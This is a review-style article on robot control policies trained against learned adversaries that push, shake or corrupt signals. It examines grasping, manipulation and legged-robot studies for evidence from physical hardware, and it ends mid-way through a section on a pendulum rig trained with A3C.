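# Physical-robot tests of policies trained against learned adversaries

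## What is a learned adversary, and what counts as physical evidence?

Adversarial training is a method for making robot controllers robust. While the controller trains on its task, a second learned model disturbs it by pushing the robot's body, shaking the object in its gripper or falsifying its sensor readings. The second model is rewarded when the controller fails. Researchers have applied the method to grasping arms, pendulum rigs, four-legged and humanoid robots, and aircraft. Most of the training and much of the testing happen in simulation, which leaves it uncertain how well the resulting controllers work on real machines.

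### Policies, simulators and the reality gap

The controller is usually a neural network that computes a function called a policy, which maps observations (joint angles, body tilt, perhaps a camera image) to actions, such as a target position for each joint. Policies are commonly trained by reinforcement learning. An engineer writes a reward function that scores every moment of a run, for example by how closely the robot's speed matches the requested speed. The policy runs many times, and an optimiser adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The optimiser maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over a run with later rewards counted a little less.

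Learning this way takes a great many failures, which can break a real robot but not a simulated one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. But every simulator is inaccurate in some way. Many reduce contact between surfaces to a few points with idealised friction, treat motors as if they delivered torque instantly, ignore the drop in battery voltage under load, and model sensor noise as a simple bell curve. A policy can earn high reward in simulation by relying on such flaws.

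Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a given policy's returns in the two. Adversarial training is one of the methods that aim to reduce the performance gap. It leaves the simulator's errors in place and trains the policy to cope with them.

Policies can perform much worse on a real robot than in simulation. In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) trained policies for a seven-jointed Sawyer arm entirely in simulation and ran them on the real arm with no further training, a practice called zero-shot deployment. One task was to bring the arm's tip within a centimetre of a target and hold it there for the last half second of the trial. A policy trained with fixed simulator settings succeeded in every simulated trial but in 4 of 21 trials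 on the real arm, a success rate of 0.19.

The standard remedy is domain randomization, in which the simulator draws its physics, its noise and sometimes pushes at random from fixed ranges, without learning which pushes would do the most harm. The policy has to work across all of these ranges, and with luck the real robot falls somewhere inside them. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train an arm to push objects to a target, and the real arm performed about as well as the simulated one. *Learning Highly Dynamic Behaviors for Quadrupedal Robots* (2024) draws ground friction between 0.9 and 2.0 and each motor's torque limit between 16 and 20 newton-metres, and applies pushes of up to 10 newtons in random directions for 0.2 seconds at a time.

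Randomization also has drawbacks. Valassakis and colleagues had to set 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task, and spent several days tuning them. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, warn that badly chosen ranges produce overly cautious policies. Randomization isn't always necessary, either. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) lists several robots whose policies transferred from simulation to reality without it because of careful design choices elsewhere.

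### The RARL game

Domain randomization optimises average performance over conditions listed in advance. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), proposed searching for the bad conditions instead. RARL trains two policies, a protagonist and an adversary, in the same simulator. The protagonist does the task. At every time step, the adversary observes the same state as the protagonist and applies forces to chosen points on the protagonist's body. The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Later work often calls this kind of adversary a disturber.

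Write μ for the protagonist's policy, ν for the adversary's, and R(μ, ν) for the protagonist's return when the two play each other. The objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;R(\mu,\nu)$$

The goal is to find the protagonist whose return is highest against the adversary that lowers that return the most. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that limits how much performance a controller may lose per unit of disturbance.

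Solving the game exactly takes far too much computation for a robot with continuous motions, so RARL approximates the solution by training the two networks in turns. Both start with random weights. The algorithm freezes the adversary, runs the pair together, and uses the recorded runs to improve the protagonist for a set number of updates. Then it freezes the protagonist and improves the adversary in the same way. The two phases repeat, and the engineer keeps the protagonist at the end. RARL updates both networks because a protagonist trained against one frozen adversary can overfit to that adversary's pushes.

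The designer also has to choose the adversary's perturbation space, meaning what it may change and by how much. In RARL, this means choosing where the forces are applied and how large they may be. With a force limit of zero, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. With a very high limit, no policy can do the task, and training becomes unstable well before that point. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem, in which a policy that must do equally well under an enormous set of perturbations ends up choosing its actions at random. The force limit is therefore a modelling decision, and a claim that a policy withstands "the worst case" refers only to the worst case within the limits the designer chose.

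### Why forces might stand in for simulator errors

RARL is more than a way to train robots to resist shoving because, as Pinto and colleagues observe, a mismatch between simulator and reality behaves like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the real robot moves as the simulated robot would with something dragging on its feet.

The equations of motion bear this out. A simulator computes a robot's acceleration *a* from

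$$M a + h = \tau$$

where *M* holds the masses and inertias, *h* collects gravity and the effects of velocity, and τ stands for motor torques and contact forces. Suppose the real robot's masses differ from the model by ΔM and its other terms by Δh. Then the real robot obeys (M + ΔM)a + h + Δh = τ, and moving the errors to the right-hand side gives

$$M a + h = \tau + f, \qquad f = -(\Delta M\,a + \Delta h)$$

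That is the simulator's equation with one force added. For example, if the simulator treats a robot body as 10 kilograms but its real mass is 12, the real body standing still behaves like the simulated one with about 20 newtons pressing down on it. Each metre per second squared of upward acceleration adds another 2 newtons.

A policy that can handle every force up to some limit can also handle every modelling error whose equivalent force stays under that limit, even if nobody knew about the error. Trying every force is impossible, so a learned adversary searches for the worst ones, and the protagonist trains against those.

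The algebra is sound, but each later step can fail. Alternating training finds bad forces but isn't guaranteed to find the worst ones. The adversary can also push only where its designer allows. In RARL's simulated walker, it could push only on the feet, while an error in the torso's mass amounts to a force on the torso. The walker's policies still coped better with a changed torso mass, so the benefit doesn't seem to require the adversary's forces to match the error exactly. Sensing errors fit the argument worst, because a late or noisy reading changes what the policy perceives without applying any force to the body. Valassakis and colleagues make this point about their own force-based method, and in one variant they add noise to the observations separately.

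Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on six simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine: a pendulum on a cart, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". They trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. With no disturbance at test time, the best RARL policy beat the best ordinary one on the half-cheetah (a return of 5,444 against 5,093), the walker and the ant, tied on the pendulum, and was marginally behind on the swimmer and the hopper. When the test changed a body's mass or the ground's friction from the training values, the RARL policies kept more of their return.

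The paper includes no tests on a real robot. To represent the real world, it uses the same simulator with a different mass or friction value. The simulator can represent that kind of error, but a real machine also has flexing links, slack gears and motor delays. The paper left its claim about reality for others to check, and part of this line of research is still done in simulation. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), for example, tests its policies on a simulated double pendulum over a grid of pole masses, and under forces beyond the limit used in training.

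The ordinary policies in the 2017 experiments trained without any disturbance. Pinto and colleagues give a reason for preferring a learned adversary to a random one, but they don't compare the two experimentally, so we can't tell from their results how much of any improvement comes from the adversary being learned rather than from training with disturbances at all.

In later work, Valassakis and colleagues also trained policies with random forces injected at every simulation step, without a learned adversary. On a real arm, these policies succeeded in 18 of 21 reaching trials, against 13 of 21 for full domain randomization, and in 17 of 21 block-pushing trials, against 7. For legged robots, Campanaro and colleagues found in simulation that plain random forces gave less robust walking than randomized physics, and that random forces above about 5 newtons on the trunk taught the robot to bounce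 on all four legs at once. They moved the random disturbance to the joints and, for half of the simulated robots, replaced it with a torque error held constant through each run. The resulting policies worked on two real quadrupeds. These hardware results support the idea that forces can stand in for simulator errors, even without a learned adversary. A paper that credits its adversary therefore has to show that it works better than random forces.

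### Three places an adversary can act

Some adversaries are physical. In *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016), a real robot arm shook the object it had just grasped, or a second arm tried to snatch it away. Such attacks necessarily obey real physics, but each one takes robot time.

Virtual forces, as in RARL, are easy to apply and can act in ways no laboratory could arrange. They can press on any point of the body at any instant, such as when a foot leaves the ground. But they exist only in the simulator, so to apply similar forces to a physical robot, someone has to push it, pull it with a rope or hang a weight on it.

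The adversary can also corrupt signals, meaning the observations and commands the policy receives or the actions it outputs. Schott and colleagues point out that this kind of adversary is the easiest to build, since it only changes numbers passed into or out of a function, while applying forces requires changing the simulator. Commands count as signals because many walking robots, including Campanaro and colleagues' quadrupeds, feed the requested velocity to the network as an input. A false sensor reading does harm only if it changes the policy's decision, whereas a push alters the robot's motion whatever the policy does next. Engineers can inject the same corrupted signals used in training into a real robot's software, so these attacks carry over to hardware tests more directly than virtual forces do.

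Some attacks do not use a learned adversary. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues compute perturbations to a robot's physics, state and observations from the gradient of the policy's own loss, without training a second model. They evaluated the method on four simulated tasks.

### "Adversarial" motion priors are something else

A search for "adversarial" and "legged robot" mostly turns up adversarial motion priors, a different technique with a similar name, meant to make a robot move naturally. Engineers collect reference motions, often recordings of people or animals, and train a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish them from the policy's motions. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the classifier learns to output 1 for reference motion and 0 for the policy's, and the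 policy earns a style reward for movements that the classifier classifies as reference motion.

Training a policy against a motion discriminator is called adversarial because the two networks compete. The discriminator scores how closely the policy's motion matches the recordings. It doesn't push the robot or corrupt its inputs, so the policy learns to walk like the recordings but gets no practice recovering from attacks.

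Policies trained with adversarial motion priors also run on real robots, so they are easy to confuse with policies trained against learned disturbances. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) uses the technique to transfer walking skills from simulation to a real legged robot, and *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) uses it to shape the gait of a humanoid that then runs zero-shot. *DAMP* (2026), also a humanoid method, lists robustness among the benefits of its training scheme. These robots may be very robust for other reasons, but their success is not evidence about learned disturbances. If a study combines a motion prior with a learned disturber, only the disturber counts as a learned adversary.

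### Four tests of physical evidence

"We deployed the policy on a real robot" can describe anything from a controlled experiment to a video clip. Four questions resolve most of the ambiguity.

1. Did the adversary act on hardware, or only in simulation? If it attacked the real machine during training, the policy practised on real physics, and the doubts concern wear, safety and the small amount of data. If it existed only in simulation, the result also depends on whether its virtual attacks resemble anything the real robot meets.

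2. Was there a hardware baseline, meaning a comparison policy on the same robot in the same test? Campanaro and colleagues compared five training methods in simulation and then put only the winner on their real quadrupeds. That shows the method works on hardware, and leaves open whether its rivals would have worked too. Simulated rankings can't fill the hole. In the reaching task of Valassakis and colleagues, four policies that differed only in how the simulator varied during training all scored 0.99 or better in simulation, and between 0.19 and 0.86 on the real arm. The most informative baseline is a policy trained with random disturbances of similar size, for the reason the 2017 experiments illustrate.

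3. Did anyone disturb the real robot during the test? A quadruped that strolls across a laboratory floor has crossed the reality gap, which is worth knowing, but nobody has tested its resistance to pushes. A shove, an extra load or a falsified sensor reading does test it, and a disturbance of measured size tests it better than a kick of unknown strength.

4. Did the researchers count trials? Valassakis and colleagues ran seven trials for each goal and method, 469 in all, and left a blank in their results where one policy was too dangerous to run. That is more than many studies offer, and seven is still a small number. Aljalbout and colleagues add that a success rate tells most when the starting conditions vary from trial to trial, and that two policies with the same rate can fail in very different ways. A video of a robot staying upright after a kick records one success out of an unknown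 number of attempts.

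## Did grasping robots improve by facing shaking and snatching opponents?

In 2016, a year before they proposed RARL, Pinto and colleagues trained a grasping policy against an adversary on a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. They presented the results at the 2017 International Conference on Robotics and Automation. One arm learned to pick up objects from a table, and the adversary shook that arm or used the other one to snatch the object away. All the training took place on the real robot, so the policy did not have to transfer from simulation.

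The experiment addressed a problem with the labels from an earlier project, in which two of the researchers had a Baxter robot attempt more than 50,000 grasps. They used a force sensor in the gripper to label each grasp a success or failure. The sensor gives the same reading for an object dangling by one corner as for one held firmly round the middle, so these labels don't teach a network to prefer the firm grasp. An adversary that knocks objects out of weak grasps can provide labels that distinguish the two.

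### Eighteen grasp angles, fifteen shakes, thirty-six snatches

A grasp in this set-up is a point on the table and a gripper angle. The software cuts small patches out of a camera image, and a neural network estimates the chance that a grasp at each patch's centre would succeed at each of 18 angles, from 0 to 170 degrees in steps of ten. With 128 patches, there are 2,304 candidate grasps, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimate when it is greediest.

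The adversary is a second network of the same design. It takes the patch where the gripper closed, rotated so that the gripper always points the same way, and estimates the chance that each possible attack will dislodge the object. The shaking adversary has 15 attacks, combining five hand orientations with three shaking directions. The snatching adversary has 36, combining nine points where the second arm can seize the object with four angles. In a snatch, the second arm pushes its open gripper onto the object, closes it and pulls.

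The shaking adversary had a very small range of disturbances to choose from. Pinto and colleagues fixed the shaking at two cycles per second with an amplitude of 25 millimetres, so the adversary could choose the direction of a shake and the pose of the hand, but not the force. It also worked from a picture taken before the grasp, so it couldn't tell whether the object had slipped or turned as the fingers closed.

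### How the adversary changes the training target

The grasp network trains on a number between 0 and 1 for every grasp the robot attempts. In ordinary training that number is 0 for a failure and 1 for a success. With an adversary it becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the grasp failed} \\ 1 - \alpha \, \max_{u} \Phi(s_+, u) & \text{if the grasp succeeded} \end{cases}$$

where *s*₊ is the rotated patch, *u* runs over the adversary's attacks, and Φ is the adversary's estimate of the chance that attack *u* would dislodge the object. The constant α sets how much the adversary counts. At α = 0 the formula gives back the ordinary label. At α = 1, a grasp that the adversary is certain to break scores as badly as one that never lifted the object. Pinto and colleagues don't give the value they used.

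As an example with invented numbers, let α be 0.5 and suppose the arm picks up a bottle by its neck. The adversary's network estimates that the most promising of the 15 shakes has a 0.8 chance of dislodging the bottle, so the target for this grasp is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. If the arm instead holds the bottle round the middle, and the most promising shake has only a 0.1 chance, the target is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

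Suppose too that the grasp network currently predicts 0.9 for both grasps. Training moves each prediction towards its target, so the prediction for the neck grasp falls towards 0.6 and the one for the middle grasp rises towards 0.95. The policy picks the middle grasp next time. Without the adversary, both targets would be 1, so both predictions would rise together and the network would still score the two grasps equally.

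The target depends on the adversary's prediction, not on the outcome of the actual shake. If the bottle stays put when the robot shakes it, the neck grasp still gets 0.6. The outcome affects targets only by training the adversary's network to predict which attacks work. Using the prediction lets the target account for all 15 shakes when the robot performs only one. But a badly trained adversary produces wrong targets, and this one had few real attacks to learn from.

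### Fewer than a thousand objects knocked loose

The grasp network started from 40,000 attempts from the earlier project. The arm then made more grasps and shook the objects at random, and the first shaking network learned from the results. In later rounds, the grasp network proposed grasps, the shaking network picked the shake it rated most likely to dislodge the object, and both networks trained on the results.

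The shaking stage took 9,000 grasp attempts over three rounds. About 2,400 of them succeeded, and the adversary dislodged about 500 of those objects. The snatching stage continued from the shake-trained network and added 2,000 attempts over two rounds, of which 700 succeeded, and the adversary snatched 200 of those objects. For all these attempts, Pinto and colleagues cut the gripping force from the maximum of 35 newtons to 7 to favour the adversary.

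For comparison, the researchers trained a network on 56,000 grasps with no adversary, because a second arm could have spent its time collecting more data instead of disrupting the first arm's grasps. Elsewhere, the paper describes this baseline as having the same amount of data as the adversarial model, but going by the counts, it had about 5,000 more grasps than even the snatch-trained model.

### Lifting ten unfamiliar objects

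In the test, each network got ten tries at each of ten objects that the robot had never handled. A try succeeded if the arm gripped the object and lifted it 30 centimetres. Pinto and colleagues ran the test once with the weak grip from training and once at full force. For the full-force test, they also added rubber to the fingers and sampled ten times as many image patches, so the difference between the two tests isn't due to force alone.

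| Object (successes out of 10) | No adversary, 7 N | Shake-trained, 7 N | Snatch-trained, 7 N | No adversary, 35 N | Shake-trained, 35 N | Snatch-trained, 35 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis pack | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Hand tool | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Water gun 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Slingy box | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Plush toy | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Turtle toy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
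| Water gun 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Soap bottle | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ring toy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Foam bottle | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Overall | 47% | 58% | 65% | 68% | 80% | 82% |

The adversarially trained networks did better overall in both tests, by a fair margin, but the gain varied across objects. At full force, the snatch-trained network beat the baseline on five objects, tied on four and lost on one. Three of the four ties were on objects that every network lifted ten times out of ten, which left no room for improvement. The loss, which Pinto and colleagues don't discuss, was on the hand tool. The baseline lifted it every time, and the adversarially trained networks lifted it only six times.

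The two water guns account for much of the improvement, with 9 of the 18 extra successes at low force and 8 of the net gain of 14 at full force. The evidence that snatching helped beyond shaking is weak at full force, where the whole difference between 80% and 82% is two more lifts of the turtle toy. At low force, the snatching stage added seven points. With ten tries per object, a difference of one or two lifts on any single object could easily be chance.

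### Did the adversary cause the gain?

Pinto and colleagues conclude that training against an adversary helps more than extra data, and that two arms are more useful as opponents than as partners. Their strongest evidence is a comparison at low force, in which the network lifted 52% of the test objects after 6,000 attempts with the shaking adversary. The baseline had more data, including 16,000 additional ordinary grasps, but lifted 47%. The experiment still has several gaps.

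The adversary trains the arm to hold objects that are being shaken or pulled, but the final test measured only whether the arm could lift them. Nobody shook the objects in that test, so the results include no measure of how well any network's grasps resist shaking. Lifting with a weak grip penalizes bad grasps to some extent, but it is an indirect check on what the adversary was meant to teach.

A test that checks only whether the robot lifts an object can rank policies in the wrong order, as a later simulated study shows. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), Duan, Wang and colleagues, including Pinto, trained a virtual Baxter in three ways: with no adversary, with a learned one, and with a person who tugged at the object using a keyboard. In the final test, they pulled each grasped object in a random direction and recorded whether the grasp succeeded before and after the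 pull. On a round nut, the policy trained without an adversary lifted the nut in 80% of tries but kept hold of it in only 40%, while the policy trained against the learned adversary lifted it in 54% and kept hold of it in 50%.

In Duan and colleagues' tests, policies trained without an adversary held the object after the pull in 26% of tries, averaged over five objects, compared with 47% for those trained with the learned adversary. Training with the 25 human opponents produced about the same average as training with the learned one. These figures support the original idea and include the measurement that the 2016 test lacked. But Duan and colleagues did everything in simulation, and they report one learned-adversary result per object.

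Measuring how well a real robot hand's grasp resists disturbance takes little equipment. In *RobustDexGrasp* (2025), the researchers placed a 250-gram weight at a random spot on an object held by a robot hand, adding about 2.5 newtons of downward force, and compared their policy with an existing method under the same load.

The 2016 experiment also lacks a control trained with random shakes. Random shaking would dislodge some badly held objects too, and a network could learn from those failures without an adversary. The closest thing to this control is the first round of the shaking stage, in which the shakes seem to have been random. The network from that round lifted 43 objects out of 100, slightly fewer than the baseline's 47. Performance rose to 52 and then 58 in the next two rounds, when the adversary chose the shakes. The adversary may explain this improvement, as the paper claims,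 but a simpler explanation is the extra training data. Each round added 3,000 attempts, and more random shakes might have helped just as much.

The gripping force is another possible cause. The adversarial networks trained on 11,000 attempts with a 7-newton grip, but Pinto and colleagues don't specify the force used for the baseline's 16,000 extra grasps. If it was the full 35 newtons, only the adversarial networks trained with a weak grip, which exposes bad grasps during the lift even without shaking. Training another network on 7-newton grasps without any attack would have separated the effect of the weak grip from that of the attacks. The adversarial networks kept their advantage at full force, which the baseline had presumably trained with, so the weak grip probably doesn't explain all of it.

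The experiment therefore shows that a training programme that included an adversary produced better lifting on a real robot than a larger amount of ordinary data did. It doesn't show which part of the programme was responsible.

### An adversary that chooses where the robot starts

Later researchers did most of the training in simulation and gave the adversary other things to control. In *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling*, Laux, Arenz and colleagues (2020) worked on separating tangled objects for waste sorting. A seven-jointed KUKA arm held an S-shaped piece of plastic hooked into an O-shaped one and had to pull the two half a metre apart without a collision.

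The robot could be reset to only four starting positions, and a policy that always starts from the same four places tends to learn only those. So at the start of each training run, the adversary moved the arm for a set number of steps, and the protagonist took over from wherever it ended up. The adversary's reward at each step was the negative of the protagonist's value function, which estimates how much reward the protagonist will collect from a given state. The adversary therefore learned to move the arm to places where the protagonist's estimated reward was low.

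Laux and colleagues trained each policy in simulation for 10,000 runs, then put five policies from each method on the real arm. The baseline was the same reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, with no adversary. They tested the policies on the four familiar starting positions and on four new, slightly different ones.

| Success rate | Familiar starts, simulated | Familiar starts, real | New starts, simulated | New starts, real |
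|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 90.5% | 80% | 17.0% | 10% |
| With adversary | 88.1% | 90% | 39.7% | 41.7% |

Each method had 60 real runs on the new starts, three per policy and position, so the percentages correspond to 6 successes without adversarial training and 25 with it. The advantage of adversarial training on these starts was about 32 points on the physical robot and about 23 in simulation. On the familiar starts, the 10-point gap is about as large as the uncertainty in either figure.

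Results from the new starting positions varied widely between the adversarially trained policies. Laux and colleagues report a standard error of about 17 points over five policies, which implies a standard deviation near 39 points. Some policies must have solved most of the new positions and others hardly any.

A learned adversary was compared with a random one only in a simulated maze, where the agent always started near the goal during training but had to reach it from anywhere during testing. The agent succeeded 27% of the time with no adversary, 28% with the random one, and between 51% and 59% with the learned one, depending on how often training switched between the agent and the adversary. The random adversary wandered near the start, so the agent never encountered the rest of the maze.

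That result may not carry over to the robot arm. The adversary that did best in the simulated disentangling task moved the arm for a single step. Laux and colleagues suggest that one step was enough because the test positions were so close to the training positions. If so, a random nudge at the start of each run might have worked about as well, but they didn't try that on the arm.

There is also some doubt about which policies ran on the real arm. According to the paper, they were trained with the single-step adversary. The master's thesis behind the paper, Laux's *Deep adversarial reinforcement learning for object disentangling* (2019), gives identical real-robot results but attributes them to a 20-step adversary. The thesis also prints the same simulated test scores for the single-step and 20-step versions, which looks like a copying mistake that the paper later corrected. The difference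 matters for judging transfer because the 20-step version solved only 20% of the new starts in the paper's simulations. If those policies were the ones deployed, they did twice as well on the real arm as in simulation.

### An adversary in the joints

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation*, had the adversary interfere with the motors. Their robot, a small claw called D'Claw that hangs from a frame, had to turn a three-armed object on the floor 180 degrees within 40 time steps. The policy sends each joint a command between −1 and 1. The adversary also outputs a number in this range for each joint, which the simulator multiplies by an amplitude and adds to the command. Jian and colleagues trained with an amplitude of 0.6 because they found by trial that it produced the most robust policy.

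They then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real claw without further training, adding the disturbances to the commands in software. Each success rate comes from 50 repetitions.

| Policy and disturbance | Amplitude 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, random noise | 100% | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Ordinary, random noise | 100% | 88% | 82% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained, learned attack | 100% | 86% | 4% | 2% |
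| Ordinary, learned attack | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Both policies succeeded in every run on the real claw when there were no disturbances, so this task showed no visible reality gap for adversarial training to close. The study measures resistance to disturbances that the researchers injected, and the adversarially trained policy was clearly better at this. Under random noise as large as the commands themselves, it succeeded in 92% of runs, compared with 38% for the other policy.

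The learned attack used the adversary from the protagonist's own training, so the protagonist had trained against it and the ordinary policy had not. This partly explains the gap of 86% to 2% at amplitude 0.5. At 0.8, beyond the limit used in training, the protection almost entirely disappeared.

Jian and colleagues also show that the learned attack harms the ordinary policy far more than random noise of equal amplitude. At an amplitude of 0.5, the policy succeeds in 88% of runs under noise and 2% under attack. They didn't train a third policy with random joint noise of the same size, so their results don't show whether training against the learned attack works better than training with noise.

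The same paper also tests a successor to the snatching arm, but only in simulation. A second robot tries to stop the first from picking up a block. This opponent learned to push the block off the table or stretch its arm across the first robot's path. Against the trained opponent, the adversarially trained policy succeeded about 50% of the time and the ordinary policy about 30%. When the opposing arm moved at random, the adversarially trained policy did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

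### Opponents other than trained networks

Several manipulation papers from 2025 use adversaries in a looser sense and report tests on real robots. The three below do not train a second network against the first, so they provide evidence on whether hard cases help, but only indirect evidence on whether a learned adversary does.

*Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) computes a grasp for a many-fingered hand by solving a game, without any training. One optimiser positions the fingers, and a second moves the object as far as it can, within a small limit, without touching the hand. The first then repositions the fingers to block that movement. The two alternate until the object can no longer move, for at most ten rounds. Sometimes they don't converge, because the object keeps slipping from one side to the other.

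In simulation, Chen and colleagues pushed each grasped object in six directions and compared their method, which trains against an object that tries to escape, with a version without that opponent. The opponent raised success by 41 percentage points on a four-fingered hand and by 34 on a five-fingered one. On real hardware they tested only the full method, which held four household objects for three seconds in 35 of 40 trials with one hand and 34 of 40 with another. These success rates are high, but the hardware tests had no baseline and did not push the objects, so the benefit of the opponent has been shown only in simulation.

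Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for object shapes that make a trained policy fail. The search moves selected points on a digital model of an object, such as a USB plug, and runs the policy on each distorted version in simulation. It keeps the shapes that cause the most failures and distorts them further. On a real arm, success fell from 90% on the normal object to as low as 22.5% on the shapes found this way. After further training on one such shape, success on that shape recovered to as much as 90%.

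The weakness found in simulation also appeared on the physical robot, and the repair worked there too. This is encouraging for adversarial training in general, because it means the simulator's hard cases reflected real physical difficulties rather than simulation errors. However, Goel and colleagues fine-tune on individual shapes and test on those same shapes, so their results don't show how the policy would cope with the next bad shape the search might find.

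In the third study the opponent is a person. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Data Collection*, recorded demonstrations in which one person steered a robot by remote control while another moved the fruit or the plate, or changed the instruction, halfway through the task. They fine-tuned one copy of an existing model, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions, on these recordings, and a second copy on a similar number of video frames from ordinary demonstrations. On a real AgiBot G1 robot, with ten runs per task, the first copy succeeded in 88% of runs in which someone moved the objects, while the second never succeeded.

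Much of that gap comes from where the fruit was placed in the demonstrations, not from the opponent. The ordinary demonstrations kept the fruit near the centre of the table, and the model trained on them also scored zero when the fruit lay elsewhere and nobody touched it. Huang and colleagues would have needed a third set of demonstrations, with varied starting positions and no interference, to measure what the interference itself added.

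## Can the adversary be trained on the real machine?

Researchers have trained adversaries on real hardware in only a handful of cases, almost all of them small. The grasping arm in the previous section could learn against a real opponent because losing did little harm. The object dropped onto the table, and the arm picked up another. A walking robot that loses to an adversary falls to the floor, which can damage it.

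### Falls, heat and slow data

In *STRIDE*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) try to reduce the experience a humanoid needs to learn to walk. Their two simulated humanoids learned within 14 minutes of data, falling about 440 times in the process. Without the method's two main components, they fell over 2,000 times on average, and half of the runs had still not produced a walking policy after 83 minutes. On a real robot, each fall would mean a reset and some wear, and Bohlinger and Peters have so far worked only in simulation.

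Those counts come from training with no adversary. In the successful runs, 99% of the falls happened before the policy could walk, so ordinary training becomes fairly safe after that. An adversary is rewarded for causing failures, so the robot would keep falling even once it could walk.

Falls damage full-size humanoids badly enough that some research focuses on reducing the harm. *SafeFall* (2025) trains a controller that predicts a fall and limits damage to the robot's vulnerable parts. The paper lists as one benefit that researchers could then risk using more aggressive controllers.

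Motors also overheat. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) loaded a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, with 3 kilograms. Under an ordinary policy, the robot triggered its overheating protection and stopped within about 7 minutes. Under a policy that took motor temperature into account, it kept going for more than 27 minutes. An adversary that pushes steadily would make the legs work harder in much the same way, so it would probably shorten training sessions too.

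Learning on a real robot is still possible. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, with no simulator and no adversary. The team designed it to be easy to repair and ran it from a wall socket to avoid stopping for batteries. But adversarial training needs data for two networks, and a laboratory usually has only one robot to collect it in real time.

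### Delivering a chosen push

In the simulated half-cheetah of Pinto and colleagues, the adversary sets six components of force on the torso and both feet at every time step, which no laboratory equipment can do to a running robot.

Laboratories have instead used hands, feet, ropes, hockey sticks and yoga balls to disturb robots. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) object in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* that such tests can't be repeated exactly. They adopted a compressed-air ram from research on helmets and car safety. Its 6.4-kilogram head reaches a chosen speed to within 0.1 metres per second. They struck a Digit humanoid with it 36 times, under three controllers. The best controller withstood an impact of about 26 kilogram-metres per second, close to that of a straight punch from an Olympic boxer.

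Even this machine would make a poor adversary. It delivers one blow at a time, from the front and at a fixed height, to a robot stepping in place. Weng and colleagues also found that a harder blow didn't always have a worse outcome, and they could not control where the robot was in its step when the ram hit. An adversary would therefore need many blows to learn which attacks work.

A robot arm can push more flexibly. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) hung a 3.4-kilogram humanoid from an arm by four elastic ropes. The arm measures the forces on the ropes, holds the humanoid up, detects failures and lifts it back to the start, which removes most of the human labour from training. In one task the humanoid learned from scratch to swing itself back and forth. For part of the training, the arm moved either in time with the swing, to amplify it, or against it, to damp it. Both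 schedules worked better than keeping the arm still, and amplifying the swing worked better than damping it.

The hindering followed a fixed formula, so the adversary was not learned. The rig could probably support a learned one, though, since it already handles safety and resets for a small robot. The result suggests that a policy trained from scratch may gain more from assistance than from opposition.

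### A pendulum with a second motor

In *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Jia and Choset (2019) avoided the problem of delivering a push by choosing a machine with one joint. Their rig has two independent pendulums, each a 500-millimetre aluminium rod weighing 271 grams. Two motors share each pendulum's axis. The protagonist controls one and the adversary controls the other, so the software can set the adversary's physical torque exactly. Nothing can fall over, and the rig can train unattended.

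The protagonist has to swing the rod up and balance it. Its motor is too weak to lift the rod directly, so it needs at least three swings to build up energy. The reward is zero when the rod stands upright and still, and about −9.9 per step when it hangs straight down.

The learning method extends A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that trains two networks together: an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates the reward *V* to be expected from each state. Several copies run in parallel and update one shared pair. After each action *a*, the algorithm computes how much better things turned out than the critic expected, and moves the actor's parameters θ accordingly:

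$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

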